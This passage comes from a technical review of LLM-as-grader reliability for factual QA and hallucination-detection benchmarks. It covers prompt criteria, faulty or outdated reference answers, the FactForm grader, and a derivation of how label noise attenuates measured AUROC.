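Methods without an LLM grader did worse than the commercial models did with the correctness prompt. Valjakka and colleagues tested an entailment model, which estimates whether one text implies another and so applies the faithfulness criterion almost mechanically. At a cut-off of 0.5, it rejected 94% of the correct answers. ROUGE-L, with the best cut-off for each set of answers (0.03 to 0.07), rejected 10% of the correct answers but accepted 49% of the incorrect ones.

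### Separating the criterion from the prompt's structure

The correctness prompt is also longer and more structured than the faithfulness prompt, which might explain the better labels. To find out, Valjakka and colleagues wrote a structured faithfulness prompt and a short correctness prompt, and ran all four versions with GPT-5 mini on the 900 answers. The kappas were:

| | Short prompt | Structured prompt |
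|---|---|---|
| Reference faithfulness | 0.409 | 0.305 |
| Factual correctness | 0.714 | 0.739 |

Changing the criterion from faithfulness to correctness raised kappa by 0.305 with the short prompts and by 0.434 with the structured ones. Adding structure to the correctness prompt raised kappa by only 0.025, with a 95% interval with a lower bound of zero. Adding structure to the faithfulness prompt lowered kappa, perhaps because the grader applied the wrong criterion more thoroughly.

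An even longer correctness prompt, with extra rules for references such as "unknown", brought no consistent gain. The short correctness prompt has no decision tree. Apart from its definition of a hallucination, it mainly adds one sentence: "Information absent from the reference is not a hallucination if it is true."

### Removing the additions

If true additions cause the strict errors, removing them should make the errors disappear. Valjakka and colleagues tested this on 140 answers that both annotators had accepted. They had GPT-5.6 Sol cut each answer down to its core only by deleting words. Human auditors confirmed that 138 of the shortened versions gave the same final answer as the originals. The average length fell from 48.4 to 15.6 words.

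Under the faithfulness prompt, GPT-5 mini rejected 73 of the 138 original answers (52.9%) but only 32 of the shortened ones (23.2%). The label changed from "incorrect" to "correct" for 45 answers and in the opposite direction for four. The core answer stayed the same, so this is good evidence that the additions cause many of the strict errors.

It is less clear why the grader still rejected nearly a quarter of the shortened answers. Some additions probably remained, since the auditors checked only whether the final answer was the same, and 15.6 words is still long for answers to questions like these.

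Many of the deleted passages were text that chat models habitually add, such as disclaimers about being an AI or advice to consult a professional. A model that adds more of this text will look less truthful under the faithfulness prompt even if it makes no more factual errors.

### Long answers and the limits of the study

The graders also did worse on long answers under the correctness prompt. GPT-5 mini, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.7 disagreed with the first annotator on 4–5% of answers of up to 32 tokens, but on 18–19% of complete answers of 96 tokens or more.

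Another 258 answers hit the generation limit and stopped mid-text. GPT-5.4's kappa was 0.56 on these answers, against 0.79 on complete ones. The second annotator's kappa fell less, from 0.83 to 0.75. People therefore found the unfinished answers harder to grade too, but this probably explains only part of GPT-5.4's drop.

Long answers contain more details to check, and a grader that gives a single overall verdict may overlook some of them. In *Peut-on faire confiance aux juges ?*, Gharsallah, Robaldo and colleagues tested this with 100 long reference answers from Natural Questions. They made five versions of each, from an accurate paraphrase to one with many false details, and checked whether each grader's scores fell as the errors increased. A Kendall's tau of −1 would mean that the scores fell with every increase in errors.

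Six LLM graders reached −0.70 to −0.86, while methods that split the answer into smaller statements and checked each one reached −0.94 to −0.96. The LLM graders were older open models that gave scores instead of labels, so the gap may be smaller for current graders.

Several features of the study by Valjakka and colleagues limit what it can show:

- The correctness prompt closely follows the annotators' own instructions, so better agreement under that prompt is partly built in. The study shows that most of the graders respond to the criterion in their prompt, but it cannot show which criterion a benchmark should use.
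- The labels come from one annotator, without a joint review of disagreements. The best graders' kappas on Llama's and Gemma's answers (0.76 to 0.78) fall within the 95% interval for agreement between the two people (0.73 to 0.88). Some of the apparent grader errors may therefore be the annotator's.
- All the questions are in English with short references, and the answers come from three small models. Larger models may add more true details or fewer false ones, which would change the error rates.

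### Answers that split the SimpleQA grader

Even with a suitable criterion, some answers are hard to label. To find them, Haas and colleagues collected answers to their questions from several models and graded each one ten times with SimpleQA's original prompt. They set the grader's temperature, which controls how random its output is, to 2.0, a very high value. They then read the answers on which the ten grades disagreed most and found four recurring patterns:

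| Pattern | Example question | Reference | Model's answer | Grades in dispute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adds information or corrects the question | Who governed Assam from February to May 1949? | Sri Prakasa | Sri Prakasa, who served until May 1950 | correct or incorrect |
| Gives an approximate number | How many stars could Annie Jump Cannon classify per hour by 1913? | 200 | 180 | correct or incorrect |
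| Reports that the information is missing or hard to find | What is the full name of the Colombian footballer Juan Guzmán, born in 1988? | Juan Pablo Guzmán Perdomo | No such player in the major databases | incorrect or not attempted |
| Hedges or disputes the question | How many years did Burt work in his department in *Severance*? | 7 | The show gives no precise number | incorrect or not attempted |

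The high temperature exaggerates the disagreement, so this method identifies ambiguous types of answers but doesn't measure how often a grader mislabels them in normal use.

Haas and colleagues revised the prompt to deal with these patterns. The original rule required numbers to match the reference to its last significant figure. The new references include an acceptable range instead. Of the 201 numeric questions, 89 still require an exact match, 84 allow a margin of about 1%, and 12 allow about 5%. The other 16 have answers that are not real quantities, such as codes.

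The ranges alone raised Gemini 2.5 Pro's F1 from 56.5 to 58.4 on the same 1,073 questions, a large effect for a change to fewer than 100 of them. Some of the ranges seem too generous. When a question asks for the "exact number" of visitors to Edinburgh Castle in 2018, the grader is supposed to accept anything from 2,006,000 to 2,217,157.

The revised prompt also instructs the grader to ignore extra information, which is why the false date in the *Hamlet* example goes unpenalized. The grader should mark a hedged answer "not attempted" unless it commits to one candidate. This stops a model from gaining credit by listing several guesses. Haas and colleagues also added more examples of refusals, but they give no figure for the revised grader's agreement with people. They repaired or removed faulty reference answers too, which the next section covers.

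### Misuse of "not attempted"

Ko, Chae and colleagues (2025), in *KoSimpleQA*, found another problem when they built a Korean version of SimpleQA with 938 questions. Their grader, GPT-4o, was too ready to mark bad answers "not attempted". It did this with three kinds of answer:

- **False refusals:** the model invents a reason for not answering. Asked for the first non-Italian winner of the International Puccini Award, one model replied that there were no clear records, although the reference names the soprano Sumi Jo.
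- **Irrelevant answers:** the model names the wrong person, or leaves out the detail that the question asked for.
- **Broken text:** the output collapses into gibberish or mixed languages.

Ko and colleagues added rules and a counter-example to the prompt so that the grader would mark such answers incorrect. On one model's outputs, the grader's agreement with human experts about "incorrect" versus "not attempted" rose from 75.27% to 97.58%. They describe the check for only that model, so the new prompt may work less well on others.

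The revised prompt also contradicts itself. It keeps an example in which a model offers three possible pairs of names without choosing one, and the correct grade is "not attempted", but a new rule requires "incorrect" for any uncertain answer that still speculates. The two benchmarks also differ on answers that wrongly say information is missing. SimpleQA Verified leans towards grading these as "not attempted".

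This matters for detector studies because some, such as OpenHalDet, leave out abstentions. If the grader marks an invented excuse "not attempted", the false statement drops out of the test and no detector gets credit for catching it. If the grader marks an honest "I don't know" as incorrect, detectors count as wrong when they don't flag that harmless answer.

### Changes between runs and missing labels

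An LLM grader can give the same answer a different label on a second run. When Feng and colleagues ran their correct-or-incorrect grader twice on the EVOUNA answers, an average of about 1.8% of the labels changed, which is small compared with the grader's strict error of 19.8%. Averaging several runs would reduce these random changes but not correct errors the grader makes every time.

Valjakka and colleagues ran GPT-5 mini twice on Llama's 300 answers with the same correctness prompt. Its kappa with the annotator was 0.756 in one run and 0.811 in the other, so a difference of 0.05 in kappa between two graders may mean little if each has run only once.

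Missing labels are a bigger concern. Some graders can return "cannot judge". In tests of four earlier graders, Feng and colleagues found that "cannot judge" was one of the least repeatable outputs and that 79–89% of the answers given this label were correct. If researchers dropped these answers, they would mostly remove correct ones, probably including many with unusual wording or incomplete references.

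The number of missing labels also depends on the grader model. With prompts that gave only the references, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash left about 0.5% of the answers unscored, while GPT-6.1 Terra left 8–13% unscored. Two studies that use the same prompt and answers but different graders could therefore test their detectors on noticeably different sets.

### Grading without a reference and grading one's own answers

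Some researchers give the grader no reference answer, so it relies on its own knowledge. According to Feng and colleagues, *LLM Judges Can Be Too Generous When There Is No Reference Answer* (Chalamalasetti and Vajjala, 2026) found that graders then tend to give wrong answers too much credit. This is probably because a plausible falsehood is hard to spot without a reference, especially if the grader has learned the same falsehood.

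The correctness prompt of Valjakka and colleagues has a milder form of this risk. The grader can usually check the main answer against the reference, but it has to judge any added details from memory. This may be why GPT-5.4's lenient error rose from 1% to 12% under that prompt, though the study does not isolate the cause. Having the grader search for evidence could help, but it would cost more.

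Graders may also favour their own answers. Panickssery and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations*, found this preference when models evaluated summaries. The effect may be weaker for short factual answers, where a reference answer leaves less to the grader's judgement. Valjakka and colleagues include results for Gemma and Llama grading their own answers but do not base their main conclusions on them.

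If the preference carries over to factual questions, it would add lenient errors for only one model and so distort comparisons between models. A grader from a different model family avoids this problem, but it can still accept a false answer if both models learned the same mistake.

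## Wrong, incomplete and outdated reference answers

A grader can compare an answer with the reference perfectly and still give the wrong label, because the comparison only shows whether the two agree. If the reference is faulty, a correct answer may disagree with it. A better prompt or a stronger grader model doesn't fix this unless the grader has another source of facts.

### Four faults in a stored answer

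A reference answer can be wrong, incomplete, too precise or out of date. The table has one example of each. The wrong one comes from *Diagnosing and Addressing Pitfalls in KG-RAG Datasets* (2025), an audit of question sets built on databases of linked facts. *Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models with Metamorphic Relations* (2025) reports the incomplete one in its review of TruthfulQA. Feng and colleagues found the other two in EVOUNA.

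| Fault | Question | Reference | Correct answer that fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Where did Andy Murray start playing tennis? | 2005 | any actual place |
| Incomplete | What are some cities that get more rainfall than Seattle? | Miami, New Orleans, Boston, New York, Pittsburgh, Montreal | Dallas |
| Too precise | Where does Dame Edna Everage come from in Australia? | Moonee Ponds | Melbourne |
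| Outdated | What is the largest city in Ohio? | Cleveland | Columbus |

Whether "Melbourne" is precise enough is a matter of judgement. Moonee Ponds is a suburb of Melbourne, and the annotators accepted the broader answer.

Numerical answers have the same problem. SimpleQA's reference for P. N. Bhagwati's tenure as Chief Justice of India is 1 year and 161 days. One model answered 1 year and 162 days, which is the total if both the first and last days count. Haas and colleagues report that the original SimpleQA grader marked this answer incorrect.

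All four faults cause strict errors. Wrong and outdated references also cause lenient errors. For example, a model that answers "Cleveland" gets a "correct" label. This is a problem in a study of truthfulness because it rewards a model trained mostly on old text for giving a false answer and penalizes a detector that correctly flags it.

### How common the faults are

Wang, Hofweber and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Persistent Calibration under Evolving Model Knowledge*, checked the reference answers to 100 TriviaQA questions against online sources. Three were wrong and another five were incomplete. Apart from the incomplete cases, the auditor agreed with every label from the LLM grader, GPT-5.4, so the remaining problems were in the dataset, not the comparison.

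The 3% is only a rough guide to TriviaQA as a whole, because one person did the audit and the sample was not random. For half of the 100 questions, one version of a model had answered correctly and another incorrectly. A reference that some version has matched is unlikely to be wrong, and none of these 50 were. The other half had 25 answers marked correct and 25 marked incorrect. All three wrong references were among the 25 marked incorrect, so wrong references were much more common among the answers that detectors are supposed to find.

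Feng and colleagues checked the reference lists of 52 questions in a pilot study that drew on TriviaQA, Natural Questions and HotpotQA. They found 38 lists acceptable and 11 partly wrong, and could not decide about the other three. These questions may not be a random sample, and matching against a partly wrong list can still label most answers correctly.

Estimates of how many TruthfulQA entries are faulty vary a lot with what counts as a fault. The review that produced the Seattle example updated 238 of the 817 entries (29%) because correct answers were missing or the stored ones were out of date. That share is not an error rate in the usual sense, since almost any list of rainy cities could be longer. One of the answers added for Seattle, Montreal, was already on the list. TruthfulQA's creators made a much smaller correction. According to *DISCO* (2025), their updated version fixes typos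 and drops outdated questions, leaving 791 questions.

Jiang, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *When Benchmarks Age*, studied only outdated answers. They used a language model to identify questions whose answers can change over time, searched the web for the current answers in July 2025, and counted how often the stored answer disagreed. They report that 37% of the time-sensitive questions in both TriviaQA and TruthfulQA had outdated answers. Most questions are not time-sensitive, so the share of all questions with outdated answers is smaller. The counts below are calculated from their published percentages.

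| Dataset | Questions | Time-sensitive | Outdated | Outdated share of all questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 11,313 | 251 | 93 | 0.8% |
| Natural Questions | 7,830 | 798 | 193 | 2.5% |
| TruthfulQA | 817 | 160 | 59 | 7.2% |

The true shares may be lower. When people checked 105 of the search results, they judged about 10% inaccurate, so some of the "outdated" references are probably still correct.

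Newer datasets can have fewer errors if their makers check each other's work. For *ListQA* (2026), a benchmark of questions with lists as answers, a second annotator checked every question and answer, and the team discarded 10% of them. The remaining error rate was 1.7%, with a 95% interval of 0.8% to 3.2%. Most of these errors were ambiguous questions, not factual mistakes.

Even modest error rates can change how models rank. Seo, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying the Verifiers*, studied a related task in which a model decides whether a document supports a statement, so the dataset stores labels rather than reference answers. Of 1,749 examples, they found 6.7% mislabelled and 9.1% ambiguous. After they corrected the mislabelled examples and removed the ambiguous ones, MiniCheck, a small specialised model, fell from second to fifth among nine models.

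### Why stronger models suffer more

As models improve, they make fewer real mistakes, but the number of faulty references in a dataset stays the same. Faulty references therefore account for a growing share of the "incorrect" labels.

Suppose that 30 of 1,000 reference answers are wrong, that a model is equally accurate on all the questions, and that its mistakes never match a wrong reference. A model that is right 60% of the time makes 400 real mistakes and has 18 correct answers rejected, so about 4% of its "incorrect" labels are wrong. A model that is right 95% of the time makes 50 real mistakes and has 28 or 29 correct answers rejected, so about 36% of its "incorrect" labels are wrong.

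*ECUAS$_n$* (2026), a paper on scoring a model's answers and confidence together, compares automatic and human labels on 455 TriviaQA questions, and its data fit this pattern. The automatic grader checks whether the answer contains a reference and, if not, uses Gemini 3 Flash to judge whether the two are equivalent. For Qwen3.5 4B, the grader marked about 153 answers incorrect and people marked 138. For the much stronger Gemini 2.5 Pro, the figures were 34 and 20. The grader must therefore have rejected at least 15 correct answers from Qwen and 14 from Gemini. These are about 10% of Qwen's "incorrect" labels but 41% of Gemini's.

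Not all of these errors come from the references. The researchers had already removed time-dependent questions and ones with nonsensical references, so errors could also be more common in the uncleaned dataset. They don't separate gaps in the references from mistakes in the comparison.

The choice of labels affected the ranking of two confidence measures as well as accuracy. With automatic labels on answers from Ministral-3-8B, the probability of the generated text had a higher AUROC (0.864) than the model's own true-or-false verdict on its answer (0.807). With human labels, the verdict had the higher AUROC, 0.895 to 0.880.

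### What the cleaning of SimpleQA removed

SimpleQA Verified keeps only 1,000 of SimpleQA's 4,326 questions, which might suggest that most of the original was unusable. But few of the cuts had anything to do with the quality of the answers:

| Step | Questions left | Removed | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep one question per source document | 3,095 | 1,231 | duplication |
| Drop questions with similar meanings | 2,871 | 224 | duplication |
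| Drop questions with similar wording | 2,664 | 207 | duplication |
| Respect publishers' limits on AI use of their sites | 1,855 | 809 | permission |
| Even out topics and answer types | 1,218 | 637 | balance |
| Resolve conflicting sources, non-numeric answers | 1,117 | 101 | answer quality |
| Resolve conflicting sources, numeric answers | 1,073 | 44 | answer quality |
| Drop questions that all the leading models tested get right | 1,000 | 73 | difficulty |

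Half of the 3,326 removals were due to duplication. For example, SimpleQA had 119 questions about when Colombian municipalities were founded. Only 145 removals, about 4%, concerned answer quality. For non-numeric answers, Haas and colleagues removed questions that were clearly ambiguous or whose sources supported different answers. For numeric answers, they checked whether the sources agreed with the reference to within 5%.

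The 145 questions are 12% of the 1,218 that reached this stage, but this is not a good estimate of the error rate in the original SimpleQA. When choosing which duplicates to keep, Haas and colleagues preferred questions that GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Claude 3.7 Sonnet had all answered incorrectly. They used the same criterion to balance the topics. A question with a wrong reference is very likely to meet this criterion, because a correct answer to it is marked incorrect. The earlier cuts therefore probably raised the share of wrong references. On the other hand, the researchers corrected some references instead of removing the questions, and they don't say how many.

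The last cut has a similar but smaller effect. It removes questions that all the models get right, so any question whose faulty reference survived the cleaning would almost certainly stay in.

Gemini 2.5 Pro's F1 rose from 54.0 to 56.5 over the two quality cuts, although part of that change could come from the different mix of questions. Accepting a range of values for numeric answers then raised it to 58.4, nearly as large a gain as the one from removing 145 doubtful questions. The final cut for difficulty lowered the score to 55.6, which is close to the 55.1 on the original SimpleQA because this cut offset much of the earlier gain.

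Haas and colleagues also report that models with search tools score almost perfectly on the final set. This suggests that few of the remaining references contradict what a search would find. However, the researchers had used models with search tools to find the conflicts, which partly explains the agreement.

### EVOUNA answers checked against the facts

Human labeling doesn't fix errors caused by faulty reference answers if the annotators also follow those references. EVOUNA's annotators did, so even a careful annotator would have had to reject the answer "Columbus".

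The annotators who looked up the facts for Feng and colleagues accepted about 30% of the sampled answers marked incorrect in EVOUNA and found factual errors in only about 4% of those marked correct. A few of these differences may be disagreements between annotators rather than faults in the references, since the two annotators' kappa was 0.74.

The two percentages apply to classes of different sizes. If EVOUNA marks 80 of 100 answers correct and the same rates hold, there would be about six strict errors and three lenient ones. The model's measured accuracy would be off by only three points, but nearly a third of the answers marked incorrect would be true.

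Gaps in the reference answers also affect LLM graders. Feng and colleagues' development data included 26 answers that EVOUNA marked incorrect but their annotators judged correct. Graders given only the references scored these answers 0.29 to 0.34 out of 1 on average, while graders given retrieved facts scored them 0.65 to 0.78.

### FactForm

FactForm, the grader that Feng and colleagues built in response, relies on the reference when the answer matches it and looks for other evidence when it doesn't. It works in three steps:

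1. **Collect evidence.** An LLM reads only the question and writes up to three Wikipedia searches. A second call condenses the results into a short factual note, or records that they don't settle the question. Neither call sees the answer, so a persuasive wrong answer can't influence the search.
2. **Fill in a form.** The grader reads the question, references, note and answer, and chooses from fixed options. It records whether the answer commits to one candidate and how that candidate relates to the references. If there is no match, it records whether the note supports or contradicts the answer. It uses its own knowledge only if the answer differs from the references and the note is silent. It also checks for false statements about the thing asked, and estimates the probability h that a careful fact-checker would accept the answer.
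3. **Calculate the score.** A program looks up the chosen options in a fixed table:

| Result of the form | Score |
|---|---|
| No real answer | 0 |
| Several candidates, none chosen | 0.25 |
| Matches a reference | 1 |
| No match, note supports the answer | 1 |
| No match, note contradicts the answer | 0 |
| Less precise than the references, note silent | 0.85 |
| Only some of the requested items, note silent | 0.6 |
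| Different, note silent, grader believes it correct / is unsure / believes it incorrect | 0.75 / 0.5 / 0 |

A false statement about what was asked multiplies the score by 0.25. The final score is 0.9B + 0.1h, where B is the score after any such reduction. "Columbus" doesn't match "Cleveland", but the note supports "Columbus", so B is 1 and the final score is also about 1.

On the 998 EVOUNA answers, FactForm had a balanced error (the average of its strict and lenient errors) of 0.077. The best of the eight other graders, the plain correct-or-incorrect LLM grader, had 0.112. FactForm's strict error was much lower than that grader's (0.082 against 0.198), but its lenient error was higher (0.073 against 0.027).

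The evidence and the form both seem to help. Without the note, the balanced error was 0.087. With the note and the same rules, but a probability instead of the form, it was 0.092. Just giving the plain grader the note lowered its error from 0.112 to 0.095, which may be good enough for many studies.

FactForm's advantage comes from the answers that EVOUNA marks incorrect, where its balanced error was 0.156, compared with 0.316 to 0.346 for the reference-only LLM graders. On the answers that EVOUNA marks correct, it did worse than the plain grader, with 0.244 against 0.192. The extra evidence can itself cause errors. For example, a loosely worded note that a gale covers forces 8 and 9 on the Beaufort scale led FactForm to accept "9", although the reference correctly has 8.

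Trusting reference matches can also lead to wrong answers being accepted. If a model answers "Cleveland", the answer matches and the note does not affect the comparison, so only the later check for false statements could catch the error. Reference matches account for 23% of FactForm's balanced error, mostly on answers that the annotators judged incorrect.

The results also depend on the grader model. When Feng and colleagues replaced DeepSeek V4.1 Flash with GPT-6.1 Terra, FactForm's scores changed by 0.033 on average, compared with 0.020 to 0.021 for the two reference-only graders that give non-binary scores. Nearly all of FactForm's change came from large changes on 4.4% of the answers, often because the two models filled in one field differently.

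With GPT-6.1 Terra, FactForm also lost its lead in balanced error. On the 285 labelled answers that all the LLM graders scored, its balanced error was 0.071, compared with 0.050 to 0.051 for the reference-only graders, although the intervals for the differences include zero. These were the easier answers, because the reference-only graders had declined to score many of the disputed ones. The case for FactForm is therefore strongest when references are incomplete or old, and most of the evidence so far comes from one grader model.

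## How label errors unrelated to the detector shrink AUROC

In the earlier six-answer example, a strict error on answer A lowered the AUROC from 0.89 to 0.63, while one on D raised it to 1. A strict error on B, the remaining correct answer, would give 0.75. If the grader is equally likely to make this error on any of the three, the average AUROC is 0.79. Errors unrelated to the detector can raise its AUROC in a single small test, but on average they move it towards 0.5. A short formula gives the size of this average effect.

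### Four kinds of pair

The formula assumes that the chance of a wrong label does not depend on the detector's score, either among correct answers or among incorrect ones. For example, a grader that rejects 20% of correct answers must reject 20% of those with low scores and 20% of those with high scores. The rejected correct answers then have the same distribution of scores as the accepted ones.

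Let T be the detector's true AUROC, a the share of "correct" labels that are right, and b the share of "incorrect" labels that are right. The measured AUROC compares a random answer labelled "correct" with a random answer labelled "incorrect". In an appendix, Santilli and colleagues sort these pairs into four kinds, according to what the two answers really are:

| Answer labelled "correct" is really | Answer labelled "incorrect" is really | Share of pairs | Chance that the second looks more suspect |
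|---|---|---|---|
| correct | incorrect | ab | T |
| correct | correct | a(1 − b) | 0.5 |
| incorrect | incorrect | (1 − a)b | 0.5 |
| incorrect | correct | (1 − a)(1 − b) | 1 − T |

In the two middle rows, both answers belong to the same true class, so the detector's ordering is a coin toss. In the last row both labels are wrong, and the pair counts against the detector whenever it orders the answers properly. Multiplying the last two columns and adding up gives

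measured AUROC = abT + 0.5[a(1 − b) + (1 − a)b] + (1 − a)(1 − b)(1 − T),

which simplifies to

measured AUROC = 0.5 + (a + b − 1)(T − 0.5).

The term a + b − 1 is the attenuation factor. In the six-answer example, both "correct" labels are right (a = 1) and three of the four "incorrect" labels are right (b = 0.75), so the factor is 0.75. The true AUROC of 0.89 is 0.39 above chance. Three quarters of that is 0.29, so the average AUROC is 0.5 + 0.29 = 0.79.

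A detector at chance keeps an expected AUROC of 0.5 however bad the labels are, while a perfect detector reaches only 0.5 plus half the factor. As long as the factor is positive, better detectors still have a higher expected AUROC. Santilli and colleagues state this condition as TPR · TNR > FPR · FNR, which is equivalent to a + b > 1.

They define "TPR" as the share of "correct" labels that are right, which is a here, rather than the usual share of truly correct answers that the grader accepts. Their "TNR" is likewise b. Putting a grader's ordinary error rates into their formula therefore gives the wrong result, and the error is sometimes large.

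The paper's main text also describes AUROC under independent errors as "noisy but unbiased", while the appendix calls it "biased toward 0.5". The appendix is right, because "unbiased" fits only in the looser sense that the errors favour no detector over another.

### A worked example

Suppose a model gives 600 correct and 400 incorrect answers, and the grader has a strict error of 20% and a lenient error of 3%.

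| | Labelled "correct" | Labelled "incorrect" |
|---|---|---|
| Really correct | 480 | 120 |
| Really incorrect | 12 | 388 |
| Share of labels that are right | 480/492 = 0.976 | 388/508 = 0.764 |

The factor is 0.976 + 0.764 − 1, which comes to 0.739 using the unrounded values. A detector with a true AUROC of 0.85 has a measured AUROC of 0.759, and one with a true AUROC of 0.80 has a measured AUROC of 0.722. The better detector still scores higher, but the gap shrinks from 0.050 to 0.037.

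A smaller gap is harder to distinguish from chance. The standard error of an AUROC falls with the square root of the number of answers, so detecting a gap 0.739 times as large takes about 1.8 times as many answers (1/0.739²). This is only roughly right because label errors also change the standard error slightly.

More answers make the comparison more precise but do not remove the bias towards 0.5. With a million answers, the better detector's measured AUROC would be about 0.759, with a very narrow confidence interval that excludes the true value. Resampling the test answers doesn't reveal the bias either, because mislabelled answers keep their wrong labels.

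The order of the detectors is also guaranteed only on average. In a finite test, any one set of random errors will help some detectors and hurt others, as Ielanskyi and colleagues point out. They labelled each answer with 14 calls to LLM graders and computed a separate AUROC for each set of labels. With a single grader, the standard deviation of the AUROC could reach 0.04, and averaging over four graders roughly halved it. The graders differed in model and prompt, so some of this spread comes from consistent disagreements rather than chance. The AUROCs of detectors tested on the same labels also tend to rise and fall together, so the gap between two detectors varies less than either score.

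### Where the formula comes from

The formula predates the detector literature. Menon, van Rooyen and colleagues (2015) proved it for classifiers trained on wrongly labelled data in *Learning from Corrupted Binary Labels via Class-Probability Estimation*. They write α and β for the shares of wrong labels in the two classes, so their factor, 1 − α − β, equals a + b − 1. Their proof differs in treating AUROC as an average of the balanced error over many cut-offs.

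Menon and colleagues call AUROC "immune" to corrupted labels, meaning that the scoring rule with the highest AUROC on corrupted labels also has the highest on clean ones. The AUROC value still changes, so researchers can rely on this result to pick the best detector but not to report how good it is.

Two later papers set limits on the result:

- Charoenphakdee, Lee and Sugiyama (2019), in *On Symmetric Losses for Learning from Corrupted Labels*, derive the same factor but show that the guarantee may fail for the loss functions used in training. Logistic regression, a common choice for detectors that read a model's activations, uses one of the losses without the guarantee. Label errors can therefore make such a detector worse as well as making it look worse.
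- Menon, van Rooyen and Natarajan (2016), in *Learning from Binary Labels with Instance-Dependent Corruption*, let the error rate vary from one example to the next. The best ranking on the corrupted labels is then no longer always the best on clean ones. It does stay the best in some cases, for example if errors are equally likely in both directions and concentrate on the examples whose true class is most uncertain.

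Chen, Padmanabhan and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Evaluation for LLM Hallucination Detection*, studied noisy training labels for hallucination detectors. Their benchmark has human-verified test labels and four sets of training labels with errors added. They report that, unlike random errors, errors tied to particular examples significantly hindered detection.

The formula has also been used outside language model evaluation. In *Differentially Private AUC Computation in Vertical Federated Learning* (2022), data holders randomly flip some of their labels to protect privacy, and a server then uses the formula to recover the clean AUROC. The independence assumption holds by design in that setting, but it has to be checked when the label errors come from a grader.

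### Why accurate models are hit hardest

The attenuation factor depends on the share of labels that are wrong, which depends on the model's accuracy as well as on the grader. Suppose a grader rejects 4% of correct answers and never accepts an incorrect one. The table shows what happens to a detector with a true AUROC of 0.85, for 1,000 answers at each level of accuracy:

| Correct answers | "Incorrect" labels | Of these, wrong | Attenuation factor | 0.85 reads as |
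|---|---|---|---|---|
| 600 | 424 | 24 | 0.94 | 0.83 |
| 800 | 232 | 32 | 0.86 | 0.80 |
| 900 | 136 | 36 | 0.74 | 0.76 |
| 950 | 88 | 38 | 0.57 | 0.70 |

The grader is equally good in every row, but in the last row 38 of the 88 answers labeled "incorrect" are actually correct, so even a perfect detector would score only 0.78. Someone who mistook Santilli and colleagues' TPR for the ordinary acceptance rate would calculate a factor of 0.96 for this row and expect the detector's measured AUROC to be 0.84.

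Lenient errors do little harm at this accuracy. If the grader instead accepted 4% of the incorrect answers and made no strict errors, two of 952 "correct" labels would be wrong, and an AUROC of 0.85 would still be measured as 0.85. On very hard questions, lenient errors do more harm than strict ones. With only 100 correct answers in 1,000, a 4% lenient error would give a factor of 0.74, the same as a 4% strict error gives with 900 correct.

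A formula with error rates in it shows both influences. If s is the strict error rate, l the lenient error rate, π the share of answers that are really correct and q the share labelled correct, then

attenuation factor = (1 − s − l) × π(1 − π) / [q(1 − q)].

This follows from Menon and colleagues' conversion between error rates and shares of wrong labels. The first part describes the grader. The second part compares the real class balance with the balance in the labels, and is well below 1 when strict errors inflate a small "incorrect" class. In the last row of the table, the first part is 0.96 and the second is 0.59.

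As a result, AUROCs from different models or datasets are hard to compare. A detector that works equally well on every model's answers will appear to get worse as the models improve. This drop in measured AUROC doesn't establish that stronger models' errors are harder to detect, though they may be.

Averages over several datasets have a related problem. Suppose dataset 1 has the 60% accuracy of the first row and dataset 2 the 95% accuracy of the last. Two invented detectors, P and Q, would score as follows:

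| Detector | Dataset 1, true → measured | Dataset 2, true → measured | Average, true → measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| P | 0.80 → 0.783 | 0.90 → 0.727 | 0.850 → 0.755 |
| Q | 0.84 → 0.821 | 0.84 → 0.693 | 0.840 → 0.757 |

Within each dataset the detectors keep their order, but the order of their averages reverses because dataset 2's differences shrink more. Papers often summarise detectors by average AUROC, as Santilli and colleagues do in their main comparison. The effect is small here and needs detectors with different strengths, but it means that even independent errors can change an overall ranking.

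### Random flips and the balance of the classes

Ielanskyi and colleagues give a simpler formula for labels that flip at random with probability p, whichever class they belong to:

measured AUROC = (1 − 2p) × true AUROC + p.

This is the same as a factor of 1 − 2p, which does not include accuracy because the derivation treats each label in a pair as wrong with probability p. That is true only if the two classes are the same size. The appendix mentions a "class balance assumption", but the main text gives the formula without it.

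When most answers are correct, random flips move far more answers into the "incorrect" class than out of it. With 900 correct answers, 100 incorrect ones and a flip probability of p = 0.1, the "correct" class has 810 right labels and 10 wrong ones, and the "incorrect" class has 90 right and 90 wrong. AUROC's distance from 0.5 is multiplied by 0.988 + 0.5 − 1 = 0.49, while the simple formula, 1 − 2p, gives 0.8. A true AUROC of 0.85 would be measured as 0.67, not 0.78.

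The paper's experiments include very unbalanced sets. On SQuAD, its instruction-tuned models were between 92% and 96% accurate. At 94% accuracy, even a 5% flip rate gives a factor of 0.54 instead of the simple formula's 0.9. Random flips still pull AUROC towards 0.5, but much further than the formula predicts.

With balanced classes, the simple formula is correct, and AUROC shifts by p × |2T − 1|, where p is the fraction of labels that are wrong and T is the true AUROC. If 5% of the labels are wrong, a true AUROC of 0.85 would drop by 0.035.

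Amit, Galil and El-Yaniv (2026) avoid graders in *Evaluating LLM Uncertainty in Long-Form Generation Using Deterministic Ground Truth* because grader noise "can severely skew uncertainty metrics". They generate tasks such as matrix multiplication, for which a program can compute the only correct output in advance. This removes the label noise, but a detector that finds arithmetic errors may not be good at finding false claims about the world.

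### What published error counts imply

The error counts in Valjakka and colleagues' study of seven graders are enough to calculate attenuation factors, although the study did not evaluate any detectors. The table uses the 300 answers from Llama-3-8B, of which the first annotator judged 166 correct and 134 incorrect. The last column shows the AUROC that a detector with a true AUROC of 0.80 would appear to have if the grader's errors were independent of the detector's scores.

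| Grader and prompt | Wrong "correct" labels | Wrong "incorrect" labels | Attenuation factor | 0.80 reads as |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, faithfulness | 1 of 57 | 110 of 243 | 0.53 | 0.66 |
| GPT-5.4, correctness | 13 of 159 | 20 of 141 | 0.78 | 0.73 |
| Claude Opus 4.7, faithfulness | 16 of 155 | 27 of 145 | 0.71 | 0.71 |
| Claude Opus 4.7, correctness | 18 of 167 | 17 of 133 | 0.76 | 0.73 |
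| Qwen2.5-7B, faithfulness | 12 of 82 | 96 of 218 | 0.41 | 0.62 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, correctness | 35 of 159 | 42 of 141 | 0.48 | 0.64 |

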